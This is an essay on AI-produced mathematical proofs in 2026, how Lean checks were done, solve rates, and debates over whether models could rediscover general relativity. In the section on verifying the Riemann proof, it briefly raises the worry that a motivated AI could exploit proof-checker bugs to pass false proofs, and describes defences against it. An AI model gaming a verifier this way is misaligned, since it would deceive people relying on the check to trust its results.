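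Several of the year's results went against what experts believed. In 2007 Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked a question about building quantum operations using a lookup table, and in October OpenAI's model gave the answer most specialists had not expected. By late November both companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any computer must solve certain puzzles. Thomas Wolf had argued in 2025 that models favour the most likely statement, whereas a discoverer asks whether everyone is wrong. In these cases, models established statements that experts had thought unlikely. However, anyone working on an open problem already has reason to consider both answers, so these results do not show that a model would doubt a belief that nobody had questioned.

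### How many problems the model failed to solve

The August announcement is poor evidence of how reliably AI solves open problems, because OpenAI called its ten results a selection and did not report how many other problems the model had tried. The solve rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, is therefore unknown. Solving ten problems out of ten would show much greater reliability than solving ten out of ten thousand.

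For October there is a denominator. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. Leech and colleagues give the breakdown of the results, from which the rates follow:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
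| Described as a full solution (63% of results) | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only (27%) | About 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete formal proof in Lean (42%) | About 156 | 3.9% |
| Counterexample (21%) | 78 | 2.0% |

The last two rows overlap with the ones above them. The figure of 4,000 is rounded, and the rate for full solutions would be 6.7 per cent with 3,500 problems and 5.2 per cent with 4,500.

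The model completely solved only 5.9 per cent of the problems, while the best systems on that summer's IMO solved all six. Both results reflect real abilities, and 5.9 per cent is remarkable for questions on which specialists had been stuck, in many cases for decades. But no one could have predicted that rate from the olympiad score alone.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a smaller test, GPT-6 Astra produced formal proofs resolving 2 of 68 unsettled conjectures, or 2.9 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points. This is compatible with the 3.9 per cent of OpenAI's problems that ended in a formal proof, although the models, problems and budgets differed. Leech and colleagues also compare the October rate with a much higher rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A solve rate depends heavily on who chose the problems and how hard they were, so the lower October rate does not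 mean that the model got worse.

Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result used $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. The model made about 17 attempts for every full solution (4,000/234), so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. OpenAI gave a much lower figure for August's ten results, $2,000 in total, but that covers only the tokens needed to find those ten solutions. The 7/8 theorem may have cost more than the others, since OpenAI said that it had not come from the standard procedure.

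About four fifths of the October results were not counterexamples, and many of those prove a statement about infinitely many cases. The results don't support the claim that AI makes progress on open problems mainly by finding counterexamples, which a program could in principle find by brute search.

### What computer checking settles

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found errors in three of the October manuscripts and withdrew them in less than 24 hours. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. Even if each withdrawal meant one fewer solved problem, the overall solve rate would fall only from 9.3 to 9.2 per cent.

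That is reassuring about the results with formal proofs, but less so about the other 216 or so. Errors are found only when somebody looks for them, and at the time of the release almost nobody had understood any of the arguments. OpenAI warned in the collection's introduction that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

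A result is riskier when it depends on other new results. In 1970, mathematicians proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. An October manuscript would extend this theorem to fractions, but its 62 pages rely on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the probability that all three were right would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A formal proof of the entire chain would remove this uncertainty.

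The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had such a check from the first day. Alpöge released no ordinary paper. He said that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports. At a page a minute for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 520 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it in one day by checking four things:

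1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it beforehand.
2. The whole library compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step follows from the rules of logic, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

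The fourth check addresses a worry that Aaronson raised on the day of the announcement. Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit such flaws. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. They also ran on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took 28 minutes. The code contains four other theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions.

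A human attempt made public on the same day shows how different the usual process is. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo that claimed a proof without using AI. Within hours, Vakil said that readers had reported problems they found with the help of several AI models, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Four days later, Williams wrote that mathematicians were still working through the draft.

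A proof assistant cannot do the first of the four checks by itself, and the check is harder for some theorems than for others. Mathlib's two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The check is harder for Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in August. The conjecture covers groups that have a property called (T) and in which every element h except the identity has infinitely many conjugates ghg⁻¹, where g is in the group. It holds that each such group is determined by its von Neumann algebra, an infinite-dimensional structure built from the group.

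Suppose, as an invented example that does not describe OpenAI's file, that someone wrote the conjecture in Lean and forgot the condition about conjugates. Two different groups of four elements would then refute it, because both have property (T) and their von Neumann algebras are the same. Lean would correctly accept this disproof, but the theorem would not answer Connes's question. An expert therefore has to compare the definitions in a formal statement with those in the original conjecture. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

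### What people supplied

People contributed different amounts to these results. For most of the October problems, the company supplied a statement and one prompt. In August, people also used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean proofs. In both cases, the models had trained on the published literature, so they could use definitions and techniques that earlier mathematicians had worked out.

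Alpöge contributed more to the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, he says he started Claude in an easier setting and then steered it towards another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A large part of a research mathematician's work is choosing a simpler version of a problem and deciding what to carry over from it. The result is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

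The October release is better evidence of what models can do by themselves, at least for answering questions. Its 7/8 theorem would have been among the most important results in number theory in any earlier year, and Aaronson remarked that it already had most of the consequences number theorists wanted from the full hypothesis. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders cannot check how much help the other prompts contained.

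### Discovery or problem solving

Aaronson called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. He expected that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers once they understood them. His excitement about the theorems is easy to justify, but he wrote in the same post that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs, so he could not have known that every one contained a clever new idea. Scientific American wrote that mathematicians would need months to find out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or are "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques".

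A proof can be a mash-up of known methods and still be a discovery. Human mathematicians also combine known methods, and finding a combination that everyone else has missed can be the hardest part of a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new, correct and important to its field, so it counts as a discovery whether or not its methods are new. People still dispute whether AI also develops concepts and theories that others can build on, an ability that Daniel Litt thought models still lacked.

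One test of this is whether other researchers can use the result. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from May's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov show that the sum-product conjecture, another well-known conjecture associated with Erdős, is false for real numbers. This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI proof contained an idea useful beyond its original problem. No similar follow-up work exists yet for the Riemann proof, and it may take years to appear if Aaronson is right that mathematicians will first have to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

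*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) objects to people who respond to each new achievement by saying that only the next one would impress them. The objection applies fairly to anyone who said in 2025 that language models could not prove important new theorems. But it doesn't apply to someone who said only that a gold medal was not enough evidence of this ability, because a proof in November 2026 doesn't change what people could infer from a score in July 2025.

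Olympiad scores have not become more informative since then. In Deedy Das's test in July 2026, four models all scored 42 out of 42, so the score does not indicate which is most likely to settle an open conjecture. The medals did come before the discoveries, ten months before in the case of the unit-distance conjecture, and anyone who took them as an early warning did better than most forecasters. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

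People had already stated almost all the questions that AI answered in 2026. One result from August comes slightly closer to being an exception. Anthropic's staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known lower bound in a related question about the zeta function's zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product. Claude had found something worth proving without being asked, although mathematicians had established the earlier bound and knew that a higher one would be interesting.

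## How general relativity was found, and which steps a model could take

Albert Einstein had much less to go on in 1907 than Claude had when it raised the bound on the zeta function's zeros. The physicist Johannes Stark had asked him only for a review article on relativity, and nobody had asked for a new theory of gravity. By November 1915 he had developed general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Thomas Wolf took Einstein as his model of a discoverer. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) uses the same case to argue that language models cannot make discoveries of this kind. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he helped build the olympiad system AlphaProof, so he knows well what such systems can do.

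### From a review article to the field equations

In his 1905 special theory of relativity, Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. Observers in relative motion therefore disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Newton's law of gravity requires them to agree, because the pull it predicts on a planet depends on where the sun is at that moment.

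While writing the review, Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life: a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. The reason is that mass plays two roles in Newton's physics. A body's inertial mass m_i measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Setting the two forces equal gives

m_i a = m_g g.

If inertial and gravitational mass are equal, everything falls with the same acceleration g, and tools dropped by a falling person float alongside. Conversely, in a windowless lift accelerating through empty space, released objects all hit the floor as they would on Earth. Einstein proposed the equivalence principle, which states that no experiment inside a small enough lift can distinguish acceleration from gravity.

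The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. A beam of light crossing the accelerating lift appears to curve downwards, so gravity must bend light. In a lift three metres wide, the crossing takes 10⁻⁸ seconds and the light drops by ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. He then realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich. In this mathematics, ten numbers at each point, together called the metric, fix distances and times. The way they vary from point to point determines the curvature. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted the theory to meet:

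1. The laws hold for all observers, including accelerating ones.
2. Gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.
3. Freely falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through spacetime.
4. The energy of a gravitational field is itself a source of gravity.
5. The full source is the stress-energy tensor, a table of the densities and flows of energy and momentum.
6. The equation has the same form as Newton's, with the field on one side and matter on the other.
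7. For weak fields and slow motion, the theory reduces to Newton's.

The work was less orderly than the list. According to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), Einstein was still unsure which principles mattered most while he was trying out equations.

In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein came very close to the final theory. *Einstein's 1912-1913 struggles with Gravitation Theory* (2012) traces two candidate equations in his Zurich notebook. One resembles the final equation in approximate form, and the other is the equation he would publish on 4 November 1915. He dropped both, partly because the second did not seem to reduce to Newton's law. He had assumed that space itself stays flat in a weak, unchanging field, which is false in the final theory. Zahavy calls this a fatal error. The 2012 paper defends Einstein, arguing that he did not yet have the mathematics to take the Newtonian limit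 correctly. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) puts the resulting delay at about three years.

Einstein and Grossmann instead published a theory in 1913 whose equations did not hold for all observers. It also failed to explain the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In November 1915 Einstein sent the Prussian Academy of Sciences four papers in four weeks. The last contained the field equations:

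R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik.

The left side describes curvature, T_ik is the stress-energy tensor, and κ is a constant. The theory predicts an extra shift in Mercury's orbit of 6πGM/(ac²(1 − e²)) radians per revolution, where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the orbit's size and shape. This is 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 revolutions in a century, and Einstein had no remaining parameter he could adjust to change the result.

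### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy takes his account of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. An earlier episode in astronomy can illustrate all three, using the rule that a massive neighbour pulls a planet off its expected path.

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. Uranus has a massive neighbour, so it will stray from its expected path.
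- **Induction** goes from many cases and results to a rule. Planets with massive neighbours have strayed again and again, so such neighbours probably always have this effect.
- **Abduction** goes from a surprising result to a hypothesis that would explain it. Uranus is straying, so perhaps it has a neighbour nobody has seen.

In 1846 that last inference led astronomers to Neptune. The same reasoning about Mercury led them to propose a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist, so abduction can fail even when it is reasonable. Zahavy also uses Peirce's term for inventing a new rule, as Einstein did, which is much harder than proposing a new planet.

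Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction to find his premises, because deduction has to start from premises and induction had too little to work with. Einstein could learn almost nothing from the data, since experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass agree to one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Following a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, Zahavy describes abduction as a "jump" from experience to axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions of 1915, but calls it "structurally incapable" of the jump that produced them.

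| Step | Had anyone set the question? | What could check the answer at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that Newton's gravity conflicts with relativity | Partly, since Stark wanted a survey of what relativity changed | A derivation of the contradiction |
| Choosing the equivalence principle | No | The equal fall of all bodies, and little else |
| Finding equations that meet the requirements | Yes, once Einstein had the list | Algebra and comparison with Newton's law |
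| Calculating Mercury's orbit | Yes, astronomers had | The missing 43 arcseconds |

Olympiad problems resemble the last two steps but are far shorter. The proofs of 2026 leave little reason to doubt that a model could do both steps. A medal is therefore some evidence that a model could derive general relativity, but almost none that it could choose the equivalence principle.

### Whether Einstein had an error signal

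Zahavy's point about data is clearest for a program that learns by reducing its errors. Suppose it predicts f(xᵢ) where astronomers observe yᵢ, and its loss is the sum of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². Training changes each adjustable number θ in proportion to the sum of

(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ.

Each term in the training update contains a prediction error, so a program that already predicts almost perfectly hardly changes. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the sun in a century, and the unexplained shift in its orbit over that time is only 43 arcseconds. Even if training did respond to so small an error, adding an unseen planet, Vulcan, would be an easier fix than replacing Newton's gravity with curved spacetime.

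This argument is convincing for a program that learns only from planetary positions, but Einstein could also read and compare theories, and so can a language model. In special relativity, distant events have no single order in time, but Newton's gravity requires one. A reader can find this contradiction without making a measurement. Zahavy concedes that an AI system could flag such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in code, but replies that finding the fault is different from fixing it.

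Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) take this observation further in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggesting that contradictions could serve as a loss by indicating that a system's current principles need revision. If both theories were written in a formal language, a proof assistant could confirm the contradiction, so training on checkable answers could reward a model for finding it.

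The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a second clue. Newton's theory gives no reason for it, yet it held in every experiment. A system that selects for theories with fewer unexplained coincidences would have had some reason to investigate it. So there was a signal in 1907, though Zahavy's argument does not cover signals of this kind.

Finding a contradiction still does not show which premise to give up. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström kept special relativity and changed only the law of gravity. By 1913 he had a consistent theory that reduced to Newton's and made all bodies fall alike. But it gets Mercury's orbit wrong and predicts that the sun does not bend starlight. Logic could not decide between Nordström's approach and Einstein's. Mercury could have helped, and Einstein did use it. *How Einstein Found His Field Equations*, by Janssen and Renn, reproduces the manuscript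 in which he and his friend Michele Besso checked whether the equations he had settled on with Grossmann explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Data played a small part in suggesting general relativity and a larger part in testing it.

### Searching for principles instead of leaping to them

Zahavy describes the years from 1913 to 1915 as mostly a search, and suggests that current systems could find a false constraint by trying different subsets of the assumptions. The seven requirements and the mistaken belief about flat space make eight assumptions, which have only 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so a model could try them all.

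But someone has to supply the eight. A system that had to pick the right seven principles from a pool of fifty would face about 100 million combinations, and most would take serious work to test. The pool would also have to contain the equivalence principle. Good pruning would help a great deal, since one contradiction can eliminate every combination that contains it, but we don't know whether it would help enough.

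The historical evidence suggests that Einstein found general relativity through a search rather than a single leap. *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019) reports the view of the historians Jürgen Renn and Tilman Sauer that he kept switching between starting from physical requirements, such as the Newtonian limit, and starting from promising mathematics. He was willing to restrict the equivalence principle when it conflicted with the conservation of energy and momentum. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, compare the failed theory of 1913 to a scaffold on which he later built the correct equations. Zahavy's division into a jump followed by deduction is too simple for this history, because Einstein revised his premises in response to what he deduced from them.

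A search can also discard the right answer. A program that treated flat space as a fixed test would have repeated Einstein's mistake. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that would avoid this by treating all its axioms as provisional. It would suggest a symmetry or other principle, derive consequences with algebra software, compare them with data and with one another, and then revise the principles as well as the equations. Physicists already do something similar in a restricted setting when they fix the symmetries of a particle theory and list the possible extra terms in order of simplicity, but there people have chosen the vocabulary beforehand.

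Much of the mathematics that general relativity needed already existed. Mathematicians had developed the theory of curved spaces during the nineteenth century, but Einstein needed Grossmann to find it for him. A model that has read both the physics and the mathematics literature has an advantage at this step. First Proof showed that models readily find and adapt relevant mathematics, whether or not they cite it.

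The harder part may be deciding which proposals are worth months of work. Shalyt and colleagues write that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", and that the best physicists have a feeling for which ideas will be worth the effort. Physicists seldom write this feeling down, so models have little to learn it from. This explanation is plausible, but a shortage of training data does not imply a limit on what models can learn.

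### Whether the leap needs a body

Zahavy calls the limit structural because Einstein made the jump by imagining physical sensations. He argues that the existing theory had no terms for what the man in the lift would feel, so Einstein drew on his own experience of weight. A language model has no such experience. Zahavy therefore recommends world models, which are simulated environments that an AI system can act in. In one, the system could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

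The premise about words is doubtful, because Newton had already described most of what the falling man notices without referring to sensation. He showed in the *Principia* that bodies which all accelerate equally in the same direction move among themselves as if they were not accelerating. Einstein went further by treating this resemblance as an identity and building a theory on it. He may have needed a mental picture to do that, but the facts in the picture could be learned by reading.

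Einstein's own testimony, on which Zahavy relies heavily, also calls for some caution. In later life Einstein often said that he had found the field equations by choosing the most natural mathematics. Janssen and Renn show that his papers and letters from the time do not match this account. His memory of the falling man may be accurate, but people's accounts of how they got their ideas are not always reliable.

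Michael Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, replies that having a body may be just one of several ways to reach a new hypothesis. He focuses on what he calls identity abduction, which means proposing that two separately developed structures are the same under an explicit correspondence. A good diagram can make the match visible. He reports that a model, given a figure about the lasting traces of gravitational waves, proposed that the figure's central mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer rightly says that one episode cannot establish general ability. It does count against the claim that no system without a body could do this, provided the correspondence was not already in the model's training data or instructions.

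The equivalence principle looks like an identity of this sort, as Balani and Panda (2026) suggest in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. They also cite Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts. Planck arrived at E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant, without imagining any sensation, so the example is evidence against the need for a body. It gives weaker support to their further claim that there was no dataset to compress, because Planck had first found a formula that fitted measured spectra. Shalyt and colleagues class that formula with Kepler's laws for this reason.

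Balani and Panda add their own requirement that a system must incur a physical penalty for its errors before it will abandon a rule. They argue that a model whose internal numbers stay fixed while it answers incurs no such penalty. Within one long answer, however, a model can reject an assumption that leads to a contradiction, as it does in any proof by contradiction. Whether it would reject a basic law of physics is unclear, but thermodynamics does not obviously settle the question.

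Another objection, by Zheng-Xin, concerns the route to the theory. As Balani and Panda summarise it, Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by starting from a hypothetical particle, the graviton, which carries gravity as the photon carries light. A graviton must respond to all energy, including the energy of gravity itself, and working out the consequences leads to the same equations without Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man. Feynman did rely on quantum theory that did not exist in 1915, so his route does not show that a model given only the texts available to Einstein could have found the equations. Yet Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, points out that Einstein's own use of energy conservation and the analogy with electromagnetism resembles the particle physicists' reasoning, so the two routes may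 be more alike than they look.

### What "structurally incapable" would require

Computer scientists have proved before that a network's structure can limit what it computes. A single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, can take two inputs as the coordinates of a point and output 1 or 0 depending on which side of a straight line the point falls. No straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so however long the perceptron trains, it cannot compute "one or the other but not both", although a network with one more layer can.

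Zahavy offers nothing like this for language models, and he reports no experiment. His evidence is one historical case and some known weaknesses of models, including papers from 2024 on their trouble with arithmetic. Einstein's route shows at most that imagining a physical situation can lead to a new principle, not that nothing else can. Zahavy does establish that success at deduction, including success at olympiads, leaves the choice of premises untested. That is enough to support the argument about medals, which doesn't depend on his stronger claim.

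The mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not directly refute his proposal, which he limits to the physical sciences. But he also says that mathematics needs its own version of the jump, with abstract structures in place of the physical world. If Dana Moshkovitz is right that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a completely new kind of code, a model without a body has at least invented an object that experts did not expect. The model invented it to answer a question people had already asked, which is still a smaller step than choosing the premises of a theory.

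Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested one part of the dispute experimentally in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave models a partly filled mathematical table and first checked how each model completed it when free to choose. In the simplest case, the natural completion adds a hidden set with one element. They then asked again with extra rules: an operation on the hidden set must change something, doing it twice must change nothing, one element must stay where it is, and the set may have at most three elements. The only structure that satisfies these rules has three elements, one that stays fixed and two that swap places.

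Fourteen models together gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 attempts when it was excluded. Some weaker models avoided it but nearly always broke another rule, so the results from three commercial models are better evidence. Those models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials when it was allowed, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 when it was not. Wolf's worry that models drift towards the most likely answer does not hold for them in this test.

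But Einstein had no such rules. The test supplies both the constraints and the form of the answer, so it resembles telling Einstein that space might be curved and asking him for a geometry that fits. Shi and colleagues say that the test does not measure whether a model can generate the constraints. A simple search program can also solve the smaller cases in about two seconds.

Models have had mixed results on tests of easier kinds of abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction, and that in both they favoured conclusions people find believable. Models that do worse at abduction may still be able to do it, and humans also favour believable conclusions.

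### Prediction without principles

Shalyt and colleagues think AI has some creativity, citing the disproofs of the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures, but they object to the direction AI work has taken. In their account, physics moved from predicting patterns, as ancient astronomers predicted eclipses, to laws that fit data, such as Kepler's, and then to theories built on principles, such as relativity. Prominent AI work has gone the other way. Early programs such as BACON searched data for explicit equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins and GraphCast for the weather, predict very accurately without providing a theory that anyone can read. A model can likewise predict orbits well without having found the law of gravity.

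They sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has contributed to the first two, but their table has only a question mark for its contribution to the third. They conclude that the missing skill is posing the right question or principle and then working out what would prove it false.

The reversal depends a lot on which systems one picks. AlphaFold and GraphCast were built to predict, and Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the trend reflects people's incentives more than any law of AI. They also list formulas for particle collisions that language models found in 2026, and these formulas are explicit laws.

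The empty place in the table is also weak evidence so far. If physicists produce ten discoveries of the third kind in a century, which is a generous estimate, an AI system as good as the whole profession would produce 0.1 a year on average. It would have about a 90 per cent chance (e^−0.1) of producing none in its first year. The next discovery like general relativity could take decades even if models could already make it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest two quicker experiments. One is to hide simple laws in an artificial world. The other is to withhold relativity from a model's training data and see whether the model arrives at Einstein's principles.

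## Tests of rediscovery with models trained on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of the second experiment in February 2026. He suggested training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The idea is older than that, since *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) credits an "AGI Einstein test" to a 2025 article about him in Time. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, by which Hassabis means a system with every cognitive ability that people have.) According to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he had also said that breakthroughs would need groundbreaking new conjectures and that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough, a standard that even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet.

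A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on a complete library of 1911 could read both papers. It would already have the equivalence principle, the step that Tom Zahavy thinks language models cannot take, and would only have to find the field equations, which took Einstein another four years. Finding them would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not refute Zahavy's claim. Testing that claim requires a library that ends before the 1907 review.

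A test of rediscovery needs a vintage model, which is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to pretend that it is in an earlier year, such as 1907, does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, gives the example of a vintage model with a cutoff of 1913, which should describe a person who does calculations when asked what a computer is.

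### A protocol for past breakthroughs

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a protocol for experiments of this kind, which they call the Einstein Test. It runs as follows:

1. The developers hand over their system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything known before it, leaving out all later knowledge. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
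3. The testers tell the system which unsolved issues scientists faced at the time, taking care not to point out clues whose importance became clear only afterwards.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply it. If the experiment was beyond the techniques of the period, they say so. The system may then design its own approach, and the experts have to get that experiment done.
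5. The run ends when the system announces that it has finished, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, it must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or something that supersedes it.

The order of the first two steps is the protocol's best feature. Developers who know that the target is relativity can adjust their system towards it, perhaps without meaning to. They can't do that if the committee might choose natural selection instead. Hassabis's version lacks this protection because he announced the target. The protocol's drawback is that each breakthrough has its own cutoff date, so testing one design on ten breakthroughs means training ten models from scratch.

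The fourth step tests whether the solver knows what to measure, which a written exam does not. Astronomers travelled to eclipses in 1912 and 1914 to see whether the sun bends starlight, but rain stopped the first attempt and war stopped the second. The measurement was feasible, so a system could have the answer, but only if it asked for the measurement.

Neutral guidance is harder to give than the third step suggests. For example, Benrimoh and his colleagues propose asking a system with the knowledge of 1905 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It is a prediction of special relativity, so testers who ask about it have already given the system part of the theory.

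The pass-or-fail criterion also gives no credit for partial success. A system that reinvented Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity would fail, although that theory was a reasonable answer in 1913. So would a system that found the equivalence principle but got stuck on the mathematics, as Einstein did for years. A failure is therefore harder to interpret than a pass. The protocol also doesn't specify how long a system may run or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

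### The models that exist

Michael Hla made an early attempt with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It first trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model card for a later stage, it then trained on physics texts, on 32,489 conversations that taught it to answer questions, and finally on physics problems, using reinforcement learning. The problems concerned contradictions, and Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* also lists a separate set of contradictions for evaluation.

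Hla showed the model observations from landmark experiments to see whether it would arrive at ideas from quantum theory or relativity. Some of its answers reportedly came close. These are hard to score, because a sentence that sounds like relativity to a modern reader may have meant little in the model's reasoning. Hla trained a second model of the same size on about 40 billion tokens, with the cutoff moved to 1905. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* describes it as familiar with Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not with special relativity.

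The model talkie is considerably larger, with 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes talkie's answer that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The model cannot be used for Hassabis's test because its cutoff comes fifteen years after general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the 1942 patent for xerography.

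In a more modest first experiment, Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understood inverse functions. It may have, but swapping a sign is also an easy guess.

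In April 2026 the talkie team was training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. In September *Time Machine Experiments* still counted the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie among the largest vintage models. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, the third model in the table below, which has a cutoff of 1913. They tested the vintage models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and asked them about historical events from before each model's cutoff.

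| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens of text | ARC-Challenge score | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | – | 51.6% | – |

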